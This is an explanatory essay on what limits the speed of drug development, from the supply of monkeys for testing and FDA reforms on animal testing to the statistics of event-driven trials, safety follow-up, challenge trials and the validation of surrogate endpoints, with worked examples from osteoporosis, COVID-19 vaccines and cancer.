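A shortage of monkeys could matter more than their price, because breeders cannot increase supply quickly. China, once the largest supplier to the United States, stopped exporting them in 2020. Long-tailed macaques, the species drug companies use most, are pregnant for more than five months, usually have one infant at a time and take three or four years to mature. A breeder that adds females today will therefore have few extra adults to sell for about four years. If there are too few animals during that time, some sponsors will have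 to wait, however quickly their studies would run.

The FDA's draft guidance *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025) proposes less animal testing for antibodies with a single target, except for cancer drugs, which have their own rules. Sponsors generally wouldn't need toxicity studies longer than three months in monkeys, dogs or minipigs if they also assess the risk from other evidence, such as early human trials and what researchers know about the target. Previously, six months was the norm. Sponsors would need no animal toxicity studies if the antibody has no effect in any animal species, or if animals have failed to predict the human side effects of similar antibodies.

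The FDA expects this to spare hundreds of monkeys a year, which is enough for only a few programmes at 144 monkeys per programme. The agency also suggests that its reforms could shorten the nine years it takes to develop an antibody. But cutting the six-month study by three months would save less than 3% of that time, even if all other work had to wait for the study to finish.

### Why a fast test can waste time

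Whether a quicker test saves time overall depends on its predictive validity, or how well its results predict what will happen in people. If ten of 100 compounds would work in patients, a slow animal model might take a year and pass eight of the ten, along with 24 of the 90 useless compounds. A fast model might take three months and pass the same eight, but with 56 useless ones. A quarter of the compounds that pass the slow model would then work in patients, compared with an eighth of those that pass the fast one.

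Suppose that a company can afford one human trial at a time, and each takes two years. If it tries the compounds in random order, the average number of trials up to and including the first success is:

(compounds that passed + 1) ÷ (good compounds among them + 1)

For the slow model this is 33 ÷ 9, or about 3.7 trials, which take 7.3 years. For the fast model it is 65 ÷ 9, or about 7.2 trials, which take 14.4 years. The fast model therefore adds seven years of clinical trials to save nine months in the laboratory. With enough money and patients, the company could test everything at once and have its answer in two years with either model, but the fast one would require 64 trials instead of 32. It may be best to use the fast model first to discard the obvious failures, then the slow one on whatever is left.

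How well animals meet this standard varies greatly by disease. Asimov Press notes that most animal results do not carry over to people, although one rat model of osteoporosis predicts drug responses unusually well. The FDA often notes that more than 90% of drugs that look safe in animals never win approval. This shows how little an encouraging animal result guarantees, but it is a poor measure of animal safety testing, because many of those drugs fail for lack of efficacy, which toxicity studies are not designed to predict. The figure also omits the dangerous compounds that animal tests kept away from people. Animal tests may also have wrongly ruled out some good drugs, and those mistakes are even harder to count. FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, suggests that aspirin might have failed animal testing.

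The worst failures happen when a drug's target behaves differently in people. In 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412. Monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times higher. Within minutes the volunteers' immune systems reacted violently, and several of their organs failed. Scientists have since developed tests on human blood and immune cells to catch such reactions, and the FDA presents these as evidence that human cells can be a better guide than animals. However, the title of the paper the FDA cites on the subject describes one version, tests on whole blood, as "poorly predictive" for TGN1412 itself.

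### Organs-on-chips and computer models

An organ-on-a-chip is a small device in which living human cells grow in channels of flowing fluid. This makes them behave more like an organ than cells lying flat in a dish do. The best evidence so far is for a liver chip made by Emulate. The company's own team tested 27 drugs on 870 chips in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022). According to the FDA's roadmap, the chip identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. It did not wrongly identify any drug as toxic to the liver.

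That is a good result, but the test included only 27 drugs, most of them harmful, so the perfect score on the harmless ones could be partly luck. The 87% also does not show that chips are better than animals overall. The drugs that injured patients had already passed any earlier animal tests, so the study provides little evidence about compounds that animal tests would have caught. A liver chip also cannot detect damage to the kidneys or brain.

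Chips save time because they use human cells that suppliers can prepare in advance, and an experiment usually lasts days or weeks. But they can miss harm that appears only after months of treatment or depends on several organs acting on one another. Researchers are also still working on basic measurements. In November 2025, FDA scientists and Emulate published a paper on problems with measuring common signs of liver damage in the company's chip.

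Computer models are faster still. Some compare a new chemical with thousands of tested ones and predict that it will behave like those it most resembles. Luechtefeld and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning of toxicological big data*, trained such models on a database that began with about 10,000 chemicals. They hid part of the data and tested how well the models predicted it. Across nine kinds of hazard, the more advanced version had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful chemicals that a test identifies and the share of harmless ones that it clears. By comparison, laboratories that repeated the same animal test on the same chemical got the same result 78% to 96% of the time.

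The models thus did about as well as a second animal test, at least for hazards such as skin irritation and poisoning by a single dose. However, much of their training and test data came from animals. A model trained to reproduce rat results will be wrong about people wherever the rat study would be. It saves the time a rat study takes but does not improve predictive validity. To predict human side effects better than animal tests do, a model needs data from people.

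### What has changed at the FDA

In its roadmap, the FDA set a goal of making animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. The agency now encourages companies to submit results from chips, cells and computer models, which it calls new approach methodologies. Under draft guidance it published in March 2026, developers should define the decision that a method will support, explain the method's relevance to human biology, and show that it is reliable and good enough for that decision. Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives* reports that a company can support an application with a method that has not been formally validated. Officials also told reporters that animal testing would not disappear entirely, and that they had no plans to offer faster reviews to companies that try an unfamiliar method.

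On 21 September, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal studies" with "nonclinical studies" throughout its drug regulations. The change makes clear that animal tests are not the only acceptable evidence, but it does not ban them or lower the standard of proof. It takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). Companies that sell worldwide must still satisfy the most cautious regulator in their markets. Outside experts who reviewed the roadmap's first year also said international agreement remains a problem, according to RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*.

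In December 2025 the FDA approved its first AI tool for general use in drug development. The tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies from patients in clinical trials, so it does not replace an animal study. By April 2026 the agency had more than 16 active submissions for new tools of various kinds, including a liver chip in the final stages of review.

Progress has been slowest on the tests that take the most time. In its April 2026 report, the FDA listed allergic skin reactions and DNA-damaging impurities among the hazards for which validated alternatives exist, but it had none for chronic toxicity or harm to a developing fetus. A British project, NC3Rs' *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies*, is examining whether one species could be enough for long-term studies of more kinds of drug. Sponsors usually test both species at the same time, so dropping the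 six-month rodent study would save animals but no time. Dropping the nine-month study in the other species would shorten the wait to six months in programmes where the chronic study holds up the next trial.

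## How long patients must be followed

Animals in a chronic toxicity study take a drug for nine months at most. Trials of drugs meant to prevent fractures, strokes or deaths often follow people for several years, because researchers have to wait for enough of those events to happen.

Many of these trials are event-driven and have no fixed end date. The sponsor sets a target, say 500 fractures, and the trial ends once the participants have had that many in total. In other trials, doctors measure something at a set time, such as each patient's blood pressure after 12 weeks, so the sponsor knows from the start how long each patient will take part.

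### Why trials count events

Suppose 10,000 people join a trial of a bone drug, and half of them take a placebo. After a month, eight people on placebo and six on the drug have broken a bone. That is a quarter fewer fractures, but a difference of two could easily be luck. If the trial continues until the counts are 290 and 218, the reduction is still about a quarter, but a drug with no effect would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials. The longer trial gives stronger evidence because more fractures have occurred, even though the number of participants is the same.

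Researchers usually express the effect as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in treated patients divided by the rate in untreated patients. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that events happen a quarter less often with the drug. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of events a trial needs:

events needed = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (ln HR)²

- HR is the hazard ratio that the trial should be able to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm.
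- z₁ depends on how strong the evidence has to be. It is 1.96 at the usual 5% two-sided significance level, which means that 5% of trials of a useless drug would wrongly find a difference in one direction or the other.
- z₂ depends on how likely the trial should be to detect a drug that really works. It is 1.28 for a 90% chance, which statisticians call 90% power.

The formula follows from the uncertainty in the estimated hazard ratio. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. If the events are split about evenly, this is about 2 ÷ √(total events). The trial is big enough when ln HR is z₁ + z₂ times as large as this error, and solving for the total number of events gives the formula.

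With the usual values, the numerator is about 42. The table below applies the formula to a trial of 10,000 people in which 2% of the placebo group have an event each year. It assumes that everyone joins on the first day and nobody drops out.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Events per year in both groups | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 3,790 | 190 | about 20 years |
| 0.75 | 508 | 175 | 2.9 years |
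| 0.5 | 88 | 150 | 7 months |

The 20 years in the first row is too low, because by the end more than a third of the participants would have had their event and would no longer be counted. Allowing for that gives about 25 years. Nobody would run such a trial, so a sponsor with a drug this weak would need far more participants or a more common outcome.

Accepting weaker evidence would shorten trials less than having a more effective drug would. If regulators accepted a 20% risk of a false positive instead of 5%, the number of events a trial needs would fall by a little over a third. If the drug prevented half of events instead of a quarter, the number needed would fall by more than four-fifths.

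A drug with a larger effect can be tested in a shorter trial, which qualifies Asimov Press's argument that better drugs do not make trials faster. Even if an AI model predicted with 99% confidence that a drug prevents a quarter of fractures, the trial would still need 508 fractures to show it, so it would take just as long. But if AI helped chemists find a drug that prevented half of fractures, the same trial could finish in seven months instead of almost three years.

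The sponsor has to choose a hazard ratio before the trial starts, when it can only guess how well the drug works. An independent committee usually reviews the results at agreed points and can recommend stopping early, so that the trial does not run longer than necessary. The committee requires stronger evidence at these early reviews because repeated checks make it more likely that an apparent benefit will arise by chance. Asimov Press mentions early stopping for overwhelming benefit but does not consider it a general solution to long development.

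Sponsors can also save time by enrolling more people. The 508 events in the table require about 29,000 person-years of follow-up, which could be 10,000 people for 2.9 years or 29,000 people for one. But the larger trial takes longer to fill, and some drugs need time to work. In an early trial of odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug developed by Merck, patients' bone density kept increasing for five years, according to *Odanacatib for the treatment of postmenopausal osteoporosis* (2014). A drug whose effect builds up like that may prevent few fractures in the first year, so a one-year trial could miss most of the benefit however many people took part.

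A rarer outcome makes a trial longer. If only 0.5% of the placebo group had an event each year, the trial would take almost 12 years to reach 508 events.

### What a strong effect does not shorten

A drug shown to work within weeks may still have side effects that take months to appear. The European Medicines Agency's *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995), an ICH guideline still in force, sets out how many people should take a drug, and for how long, before approval. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions.

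The guideline assumes that most side effects first occur within a few months of starting treatment, so it recommends short exposure for many people and long exposure for few. The rule of three helps explain the numbers. If none of n people has had a side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its true risk is below 3/n. This is because, if the risk is p, the chance that all n people escape the side effect is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

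| Time on the drug | People the guideline asks for | Risk that zero cases would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | About 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% |
| 12 months | 100 | 3% |

A 3% yearly risk would mean 30,000 cases a year among a million patients. The guideline explicitly allows this gap, stating that trials are not expected to reveal much about side effects that occur in fewer than one person in 1,000. It calls for more participants or longer treatment when animal studies suggest late harm or when the benefit is small. A drug given to healthy people to prevent a disease may also need a larger trial, since only some of them would benefit.

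In the best case in the first table, showing that the drug works takes seven months. Under these rules, the sponsor can usually apply for approval with six months of safety data. The United States and Japan require the 12-month data before approval, while the European Union can accept them afterwards. The 12-month results can arrive during a standard FDA review, which takes about ten months.

The same rule is stricter for drugs with priority review, whose US applications must include the 12-month data from the start. The sponsor would wait five months to apply, but the review would be only four months shorter. The sponsor can avoid that wait if 100 patients from earlier trials have stayed on the intended dose for a year.

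The rule of three works only for side effects that people rarely get without the drug. People also have strokes without the drug, so researchers have to compare rates, using the same event formula for harm as for benefit. Detecting a one-third increase in strokes takes 508 strokes, as does detecting a one-quarter reduction, because ln(4/3) and ln(3/4) differ only in sign. If 0.4% of the placebo group had a stroke each year, a trial of 16,000 people would take almost seven years to record that many.

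Romosozumab, an osteoporosis drug approved in 2019, shows how long a question about rare harms can stay open. In a trial described in *Sclerostin and Cardiovascular Disease*, the odds of a major heart or circulatory event were 31% higher with romosozumab than with alendronate, an older drug. A second large trial found no such imbalance between romosozumab and a placebo. A later analysis that pooled four studies put the relative risk at 1.14, with a plausible range from 0.83 to 1.57, so the drug might reduce such events by a sixth or increase them by more than half. The trials had enough patients to measure the effect on fractures, but too few to settle whether the drug affects much rarer heart and circulatory events.

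Gene therapy needs the longest follow-up, because a single treatment can permanently change a patient's cells. Around 2000, doctors in Paris treated boys born without a working immune system, using a virus to insert a healthy copy of the missing gene. The boys' immune systems recovered, but the virus had inserted itself near genes that control cell growth, which caused leukaemia in four of the nine successfully treated patients. The cases appeared between two and a half and six years after treatment, so a trial with one year of follow-up would have missed them.

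The FDA now recommends following patients for up to 15 years after treatments that insert genes into their DNA. Most of this follow-up happens after approval, so it doesn't have to delay the first patients' access. But a company that tries to make its gene-carrying virus safer may have to wait years to learn whether the change worked. Reducing late side effects can therefore be slow even when approvals are quick, because each redesign depends on the results of the last.

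### Osteoporosis: a good animal model and a slow trial

Osteoporosis weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it in rats by removing the animals' ovaries. Asimov Press credits this unusually predictive model for osteoporosis drugs' 83.7% success rate in Phase III trials, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet it counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development. The main reason it gives is that Phase III trials for osteoporosis typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

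IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from an American think tank, gives the same range for participants and duration. Its examples are Merck's odanacatib programme, with more than 16,000 women, and the two main romosozumab trials, with over 11,000 participants combined. Several earlier trials were smaller. *Do bisphosphonates cause femoral insufficiency fractures?* describes an alendronate trial with 6,549 women and a zoledronic acid trial with 7,736. The FREEDOM trial of denosumab, an antibody drug, followed 7,808 women for three years, according to *Preventing Hip (Proximal Femoral) Fractures*. "Typically" is therefore too strong, and 6,500 to 16,000 participants would be a better range.

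Hip fractures are much of the reason osteoporosis trials are so large. They are the most dangerous kind of fracture, with about a 25% chance of death within a year, but they are rare even among women with osteoporosis. In FREEDOM, about 1.2% of the women on placebo broke a hip in three years, compared with 0.7% of those on denosumab, a reduction of about 40%. By the formula, a trial needs roughly 160 hip fractures to detect a reduction that large with 90% power. FREEDOM found a significant benefit with only about 75, but a trial with that many would miss a 40% reduction about four times in ten.

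At FREEDOM's rates, a trial of 10,000 women would record 160 hip fractures in five years, and a trial of 16,000 would record that many in a little over three. Those figures are very close to the two ends of Asimov Press's range.

Trials can be shorter if they count a wider set of fractures. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* lists the rates of fractures outside the spine in 15 trials. In the main odanacatib trial, women without diabetes had 21.7 such fractures per 1,000 person-years on placebo and 15.8 on the drug, almost the same rates as in the 2.9-year example above. At those rates, a trial of 16,000 women could detect the difference in about 17 months. A sponsor that also wants to show an effect on hip fractures still has to follow patients for longer.

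The 83.7% success rate is harder to trace. The closest match is a benchmark from GlobalData, a company that sells industry statistics. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes it as 83% for postmenopausal osteoporosis drugs moving from Phase III towards an application for approval. Elsewhere, it quotes a GlobalData rate of 67% for all osteoporosis drugs, so the rate depends heavily on which trials are counted. One of the drugs that GlobalData compares with the 83% benchmark is a near copy of denosumab. If the benchmark includes such copies, they would raise it, because a copy of a drug that works seldom fails.

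The rate for a whole programme is much lower. According to *Novel bioactive compounds in the treatment of osteoporosis*, fewer than 15% of the osteoporosis drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2020 won approval, only slightly better than the one in ten for drugs in general. Some failed because they did too little for human bone, and others because they affected something else in the body. A good rat model of bone loss helps with the first problem but may not help with the second.

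Odanacatib had the second problem. Its main trial was event-driven, and in 2012 Merck announced that the trial would end early because the benefit was already clear. The company kept following the women, and in 2016 it abandoned the drug after further analysis showed an increased risk of stroke, which no study of the rats' bones could have revealed. According to IFP, the programme lasted 12 years and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money.

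Existing treatments also make it harder to test new ones. Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, argued in 2008 that the partly effective treatments already available were raising the standard of evidence for new ones. By the formula, a trial comparing a placebo with a new drug that prevents half of all fractures needs 88 events, which take seven months in the example with 10,000 people. Suppose instead that doctors already have a drug that prevents 40%, and the sponsor has to show that the new one is better. The hazard ratio between the two drugs is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, and the trial needs about 1,260 events. Fractures are also rarer because everyone in the trial is on an effective drug, so the trial would take more than 11 years.

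Long trials discourage companies from starting work on a disease. Asimov Press cites a 2015 study of cancer research that estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise research and development investment by 7% to 23%. The chief executive of a small company with an osteoporosis drug told IFP that a Phase III trial measuring fractures would be too expensive for a firm like hers.

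In December 2025 the FDA (2025) agreed to accept a change in hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate for fractures. IFP expects trials to shrink to between 500 and 1,000 patients. A trial of that size could measure the effect on bone, but it would have almost no chance of detecting an increase in strokes like the one seen with odanacatib. Under the European Medicines Agency guideline, a drug may need a larger safety database when a surrogate is the only evidence that it works.

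### A vaccine trial that took months

Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their COVID-19 vaccine on 27 July 2020. About 44,000 people joined, half of whom received two doses of the vaccine three weeks apart. The companies planned a final analysis after 164 cases of COVID-19. They had also intended to check the results at 32 cases, but dropped that analysis after talks with the FDA. When they announced a first result on 9 November, there had been 94 cases. By 18 November there had been 170, with 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, which gives a hazard ratio of about 0.05.

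For an effect that strong, the formula gives about five cases. It is not reliable for such small numbers, but it shows how little evidence the trial needed to show that the vaccine had some effect. Dario Amodei has cited this vaccine to argue that treatments that work very well can get through trials much faster, but the vaccine's strength was probably not the main reason this trial was fast. A vaccine that prevented only half of cases would have needed 88 cases to show that it worked at all, and the trial would have passed that number by early November too. COVID-19 was spreading quickly, and with 44,000 people in the trial, less than 1% of the placebo group had to fall ill.

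Safety follow-up then helped set the date of authorisation. In October the FDA had told vaccine companies that at least half of their participants should be followed for two months after the last dose before it would consider emergency authorisation. It chose two months because side effects caused by vaccines generally begin within six weeks. With three weeks between doses, Pfizer and BioNTech could not have met this condition before mid-October even if every participant had joined on the first day. They met it in the third week of November, applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December. The efficacy result had come less than two weeks before the application, so the trial had enough cases and enough safety data at almost the same time.

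The trial could not detect very rare side effects. If none of the roughly 22,000 vaccinated participants had a particular reaction, its risk could still be as high as about one in 7,300, by the rule of three. In 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine, doctors found that vaccines of this type occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Early US figures showed about 40 reported cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29, or one in 25,000. At that rate, a trial would have needed about 75,000 vaccinated males in this age group to have a 95% chance of including even one case.

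The trial also could not show how long protection would last, because finding out whether a vaccine still works after a year requires following recipients for a year, however many there are.

### Making events happen sooner

Researchers can shorten an event-driven trial by enrolling people at higher risk. In *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk*, the rate of fractures outside the spine among women without diabetes who took a placebo ranged from 18.3 to 60.1 per 1,000 person-years, depending on the trial. For a drug that prevents a quarter of fractures, a trial of 10,000 women would last just over three years at the lowest rate and just under one at the highest. The trials also differed in other ways, so the choice of participants does not explain the whole gap. High-risk patients are also harder to find, and a drug whose benefits outweigh its side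 effects in frail 80-year-olds may not be worth taking for healthier women of 60.

For infections, the event rate also depends on the outbreak, and a successful public health campaign can leave a vaccine trial with too few cases. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, researchers planned a vaccine trial in Liberia with about 28,000 people. Cases fell so quickly in early 2015 that the researchers stopped enrolling at 1,500 people and could not measure whether the vaccines prevented the disease.

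In a human challenge trial, researchers avoid this wait by deliberately exposing volunteers to the pathogen. Suppose that half of unvaccinated volunteers become infected and a vaccine prevents 90% of infections. With 20 people in each group, researchers would expect ten infections among the unvaccinated and one among the vaccinated. A vaccine with no effect would produce a difference that large only about three times in 1,000. The result could be ready a few weeks after exposure.

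In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine, Vaxchora, largely because of a trial in which volunteers took the vaccine or a placebo and later drank cholera bacteria. The vaccine prevented about 90% of moderate and severe cases when volunteers drank the bacteria ten days after vaccination. The researchers still had to wait three months to measure protection at three months, which was about 80%.

Challenge trials also take time to prepare. Researchers have to produce a pure supply of the germ, find a dose that infects people without making them dangerously ill, and persuade an ethics committee that the risk is acceptable. The first COVID-19 challenge study, in Britain, began exposing volunteers to the virus in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. About half of its 36 healthy participants, aged 18 to 29, became infected, and none became seriously ill. Researchers could learn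 little from those results about 80-year-olds, who had the most to gain from a vaccine but could not ethically be infected.

This approach is suitable only for infections that doctors can treat or that are usually mild in healthy adults, and it cannot shorten the wait for fractures or heart attacks. It also provides little evidence about safety. If 50 vaccinated volunteers have no serious side effects, the true risk could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. More than 3,000 people received the cholera vaccine before its approval, most of them in trials that did not deliberately expose anyone to cholera.

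## Measurements that give an answer before the disease does

Trials can also finish sooner if researchers measure something that changes before patients break a bone, have a stroke or die. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, but showing that it prevents strokes may take years. Regulators accept blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint, so a company can get approval for a blood pressure drug without counting strokes.

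A surrogate also makes trials smaller. In a trial that counts fractures, most participants never break a bone, so each of them adds little information. If researchers measure bone density instead, every participant counts. The number of people needed in two groups of equal size is then:

participants needed = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (s ÷ d)²

Here d is the difference in average change between the drug and placebo groups, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the change varies from person to person. The z values are the same as in the formula for events. Suppose a drug raises hip bone density by three percentage points more than a placebo over two years, and the standard deviation is four points. The trial needs 42 × (4 ÷ 3)², or about 75 people. The fracture trial in the earlier example needed 10,000 people for almost three years, although a sponsor would enrol more than 75 people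 in the bone density trial to look for side effects.

All of this depends on a better measurement meaning a better outcome for patients, and sometimes it doesn't.

### When the marker improves and patients die

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first gave patients a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

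The extra beats predicted death, but mostly because they were a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs removed that sign and apparently made fatal rhythms more likely. An AI model trained on the records of heart patients in 1985 would have correctly predicted that people with fewer extra beats live longer. It might also have given researchers reason to suspect the drugs, but someone would still have had to count deaths to settle the question.

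A correlation among patients is therefore not enough. According to SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school, an international report on surrogates asks for proof that a marker predicts the clinical effects of treatments. To get it, researchers collect completed trials that measured both the marker and the clinical endpoint. They plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the marker on one axis and its effect on the clinical endpoint on the other. A statistic called R² measures how closely the points follow a line, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). According to IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, researchers often call a value above 0.65 strong, although regulators accept diastolic blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke with a value of only 0.58.

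Validating a surrogate takes many trials, because it means comparing treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the disease, and even a trial with 10,000 patients supplies only one data point. Researchers must also have followed the patients in each trial until enough had fallen ill.

LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, passes this test well. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined 26 trials of statins with about 170,000 participants. Major heart and circulatory events fell by about 22% for each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL. Researchers could use that result to predict the effect of a different kind of drug. Ezetimibe, which reduces the absorption of cholesterol from the gut, lowered LDL by a further 0.4 millimoles per litre in people who were already taking a statin. The expected reduction in events was:

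1 − 0.78^0.4 ≈ 0.09, or 9%

The actual trial followed 18,144 patients for a median of six years and found a reduction of 6%.

Even LDL can be misleading. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib lowered it by about 25% and raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, by 72%. Pfizer stopped the main trial in 2006 because too many patients on the drug were dying. In the final count, 93 of them had died, compared with 59 in the other group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, and a cholesterol test cannot detect harm that a drug does in other ways.

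### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Doctors have used bone density scans since the 1980s to diagnose osteoporosis, and researchers once used them as an endpoint in drug trials. A fluoride trial published in 1990 undermined that use. Fluoride raised the density of women's spines by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. IFP explains that fluoride changes the mineral in bone, which makes the bone denser but more brittle. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone, so the fluoride result was little guide to their effects. From the mid-1990s, developers of new drugs nevertheless had to show that the drugs prevented fractures.

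In 2013 academics founded the SABRE project to test whether changes in bone density predict fractures across trials. Companies had already measured both in almost every trial they ran, so the team needed no new patients.

| Period | What happened | Main reason it took so long |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2018 | The team collected and analysed patient records from some 50 trials | Access to data |
| 2018 to 2023 | It sent the FDA a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence | An untried procedure with repeated exchanges |
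| November 2023 to December 2025 | The FDA reviewed the evidence and decided | Regulatory review |

Dennis Black, one of the project's leaders, told his university, UCSF, that the records came from about 15 companies and covered 160,000 patients. Some datasets had changed hands in mergers, so the team had to trace their owners. Most companies were willing to help, but their lawyers had to agree on terms, and nobody could share interim results from ongoing trials.

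SABRE was short of money throughout. It raised about $2 million in total, including a grant from the National Dairy Council, and its leaders did the work while also teaching and seeing patients. Black told IFP that hiring more people to handle the data would have sped it up. A single Phase III trial that counts fractures can cost 250 times what SABRE raised, but every company can use a marker for free once the FDA has qualified it, so none has much reason to pay for getting one qualified. Two of the five surrogates now going through the FDA's programme have private sponsors. Both measure liver stiffness, using technology that their sponsors own.

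The team had the scientific result by 2018 and published it over the next two years. At least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65 for spine fractures and for fractures elsewhere. The relationship was weaker for hip fractures, which are rarer, so the team also estimated the smallest change that would predict a benefit, which was a 3.18% increase in hip density. Only drugs that had already prevented fractures in large trials, such as denosumab, exceeded that threshold.

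The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research, which supported the project, announced the full submission on 9 November 2023 (ASBMR, 2023). In March 2024 the FDA promised a ruling within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but it missed that date by 11 months. In the meantime, it allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density in its Phase III trial.

The patients had already had their fractures, so none of the 12 years was spent waiting for bones to break, and little was spent thinking. AI could have sped up the analysis and perhaps the tedious work of converting 50 sets of records into one format. Asimov Press expects AI to help find candidate markers and compare data across trials, but considers institutional reform more important.

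The FDA's decision will probably reduce costs more than waiting time. IFP had expected trials to take less than 18 months, but the FDA qualified the change in hip density at 24 months. The agency estimates that fracture trials take two to five years, so follow-up will be between zero and three years shorter. Sponsors will also save time on recruitment because they need perhaps a tenth as many patients.

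IFP warns that a newly discovered marker could take several decades to validate, because researchers would first have to generate the data. A blood marker may take less time if frozen samples remain from old trials, since a laboratory can measure the marker in them and compare the results with what happened to the patients.

### Approving first and checking later

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that hasn't been fully validated but is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

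The record for cancer drugs is mixed. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had full approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. There was evidence for only 20 of the 46 that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had often granted full approval because the drug improved another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grows.

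Bevacizumab for breast cancer is a well-known case of a surrogate that failed. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2008 after a trial in which the drug delayed the growth of advanced tumours by more than five months. In later trials the delay was shorter and patients did not live longer. The agency withdrew the approval in 2011, after patients had taken a drug with serious side effects for almost four years. But when a surrogate is sound, patients get an effective drug years earlier. Outsiders find it hard to judge in advance which surrogates are sound. The FDA publishes tables of the ones it accepts, but FAS's *Confirming Hope* points out that they omit the evidence behind each.

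The FDA is preparing to use a new surrogate in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Newly diagnosed patients live for a median of seven to ten years, so a trial that counts deaths can take very long. Companies have mostly measured the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount instead, but that share now exceeds 90% among newly diagnosed patients, so a better drug can raise it only slightly. The new surrogate is based on minimal residual disease (MRD), a more sensitive measure. A laboratory test can find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal cells in the patient's marrow. Doctors call the result MRD-negative if a patient in complete remission has fewer cancer cells than that.

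In April 2024 the FDA's outside advisers agreed unanimously that minimal residual disease (MRD) could support accelerated approval. The pooled trials they reviewed linked MRD strongly to survival among individual patients, but less strongly across trials. The weaker link across trials is a reason to ask for confirmation, and the FDA's draft guidance *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (January 2026) proposes a quick way to get it. A company would run one randomised trial and measure MRD after, for example, nine or 12 months. If the result was good enough for accelerated approval, the company would keep following the same patients to see how long they lived. It would have to finish enrolment before the early analysis, because patients on the older treatment might leave if the results leaked.

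The draft does not cover maintenance treatment or early myeloma without symptoms, for which the agency considers the data insufficient. According to RAPS's *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*, respondents asked for more examples and for similar rules in other blood cancers.

### Whether shorter trials attract more research

Surrogates may also affect which drugs companies decide to test. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013, published in a journal in 2015), Budish, Roin and Williams estimate that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. They note that a US patent lasts 20 years and that companies usually file for one when they discover a drug, so each year of testing uses up a year of protection, although the law can restore up to five years.

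Two prostate cancer trials illustrate the problem. In patients whose cancer had spread, researchers needed a median follow-up of about 13 months to show that a treatment extended life, and the trial took three years. In patients whose cancer had not spread, the median follow-up was nine years and the trial took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

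Budish and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general by dividing cancers into 201 groups by type and stage. They took survival rates from a US patient registry and counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. Cancers that had spread to distant organs had a five-year survival rate of about 10% and almost 12,000 trials, while those that had not spread had a survival rate of about 70% and roughly 6,000 trials. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a ten-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with about 9% fewer trials.

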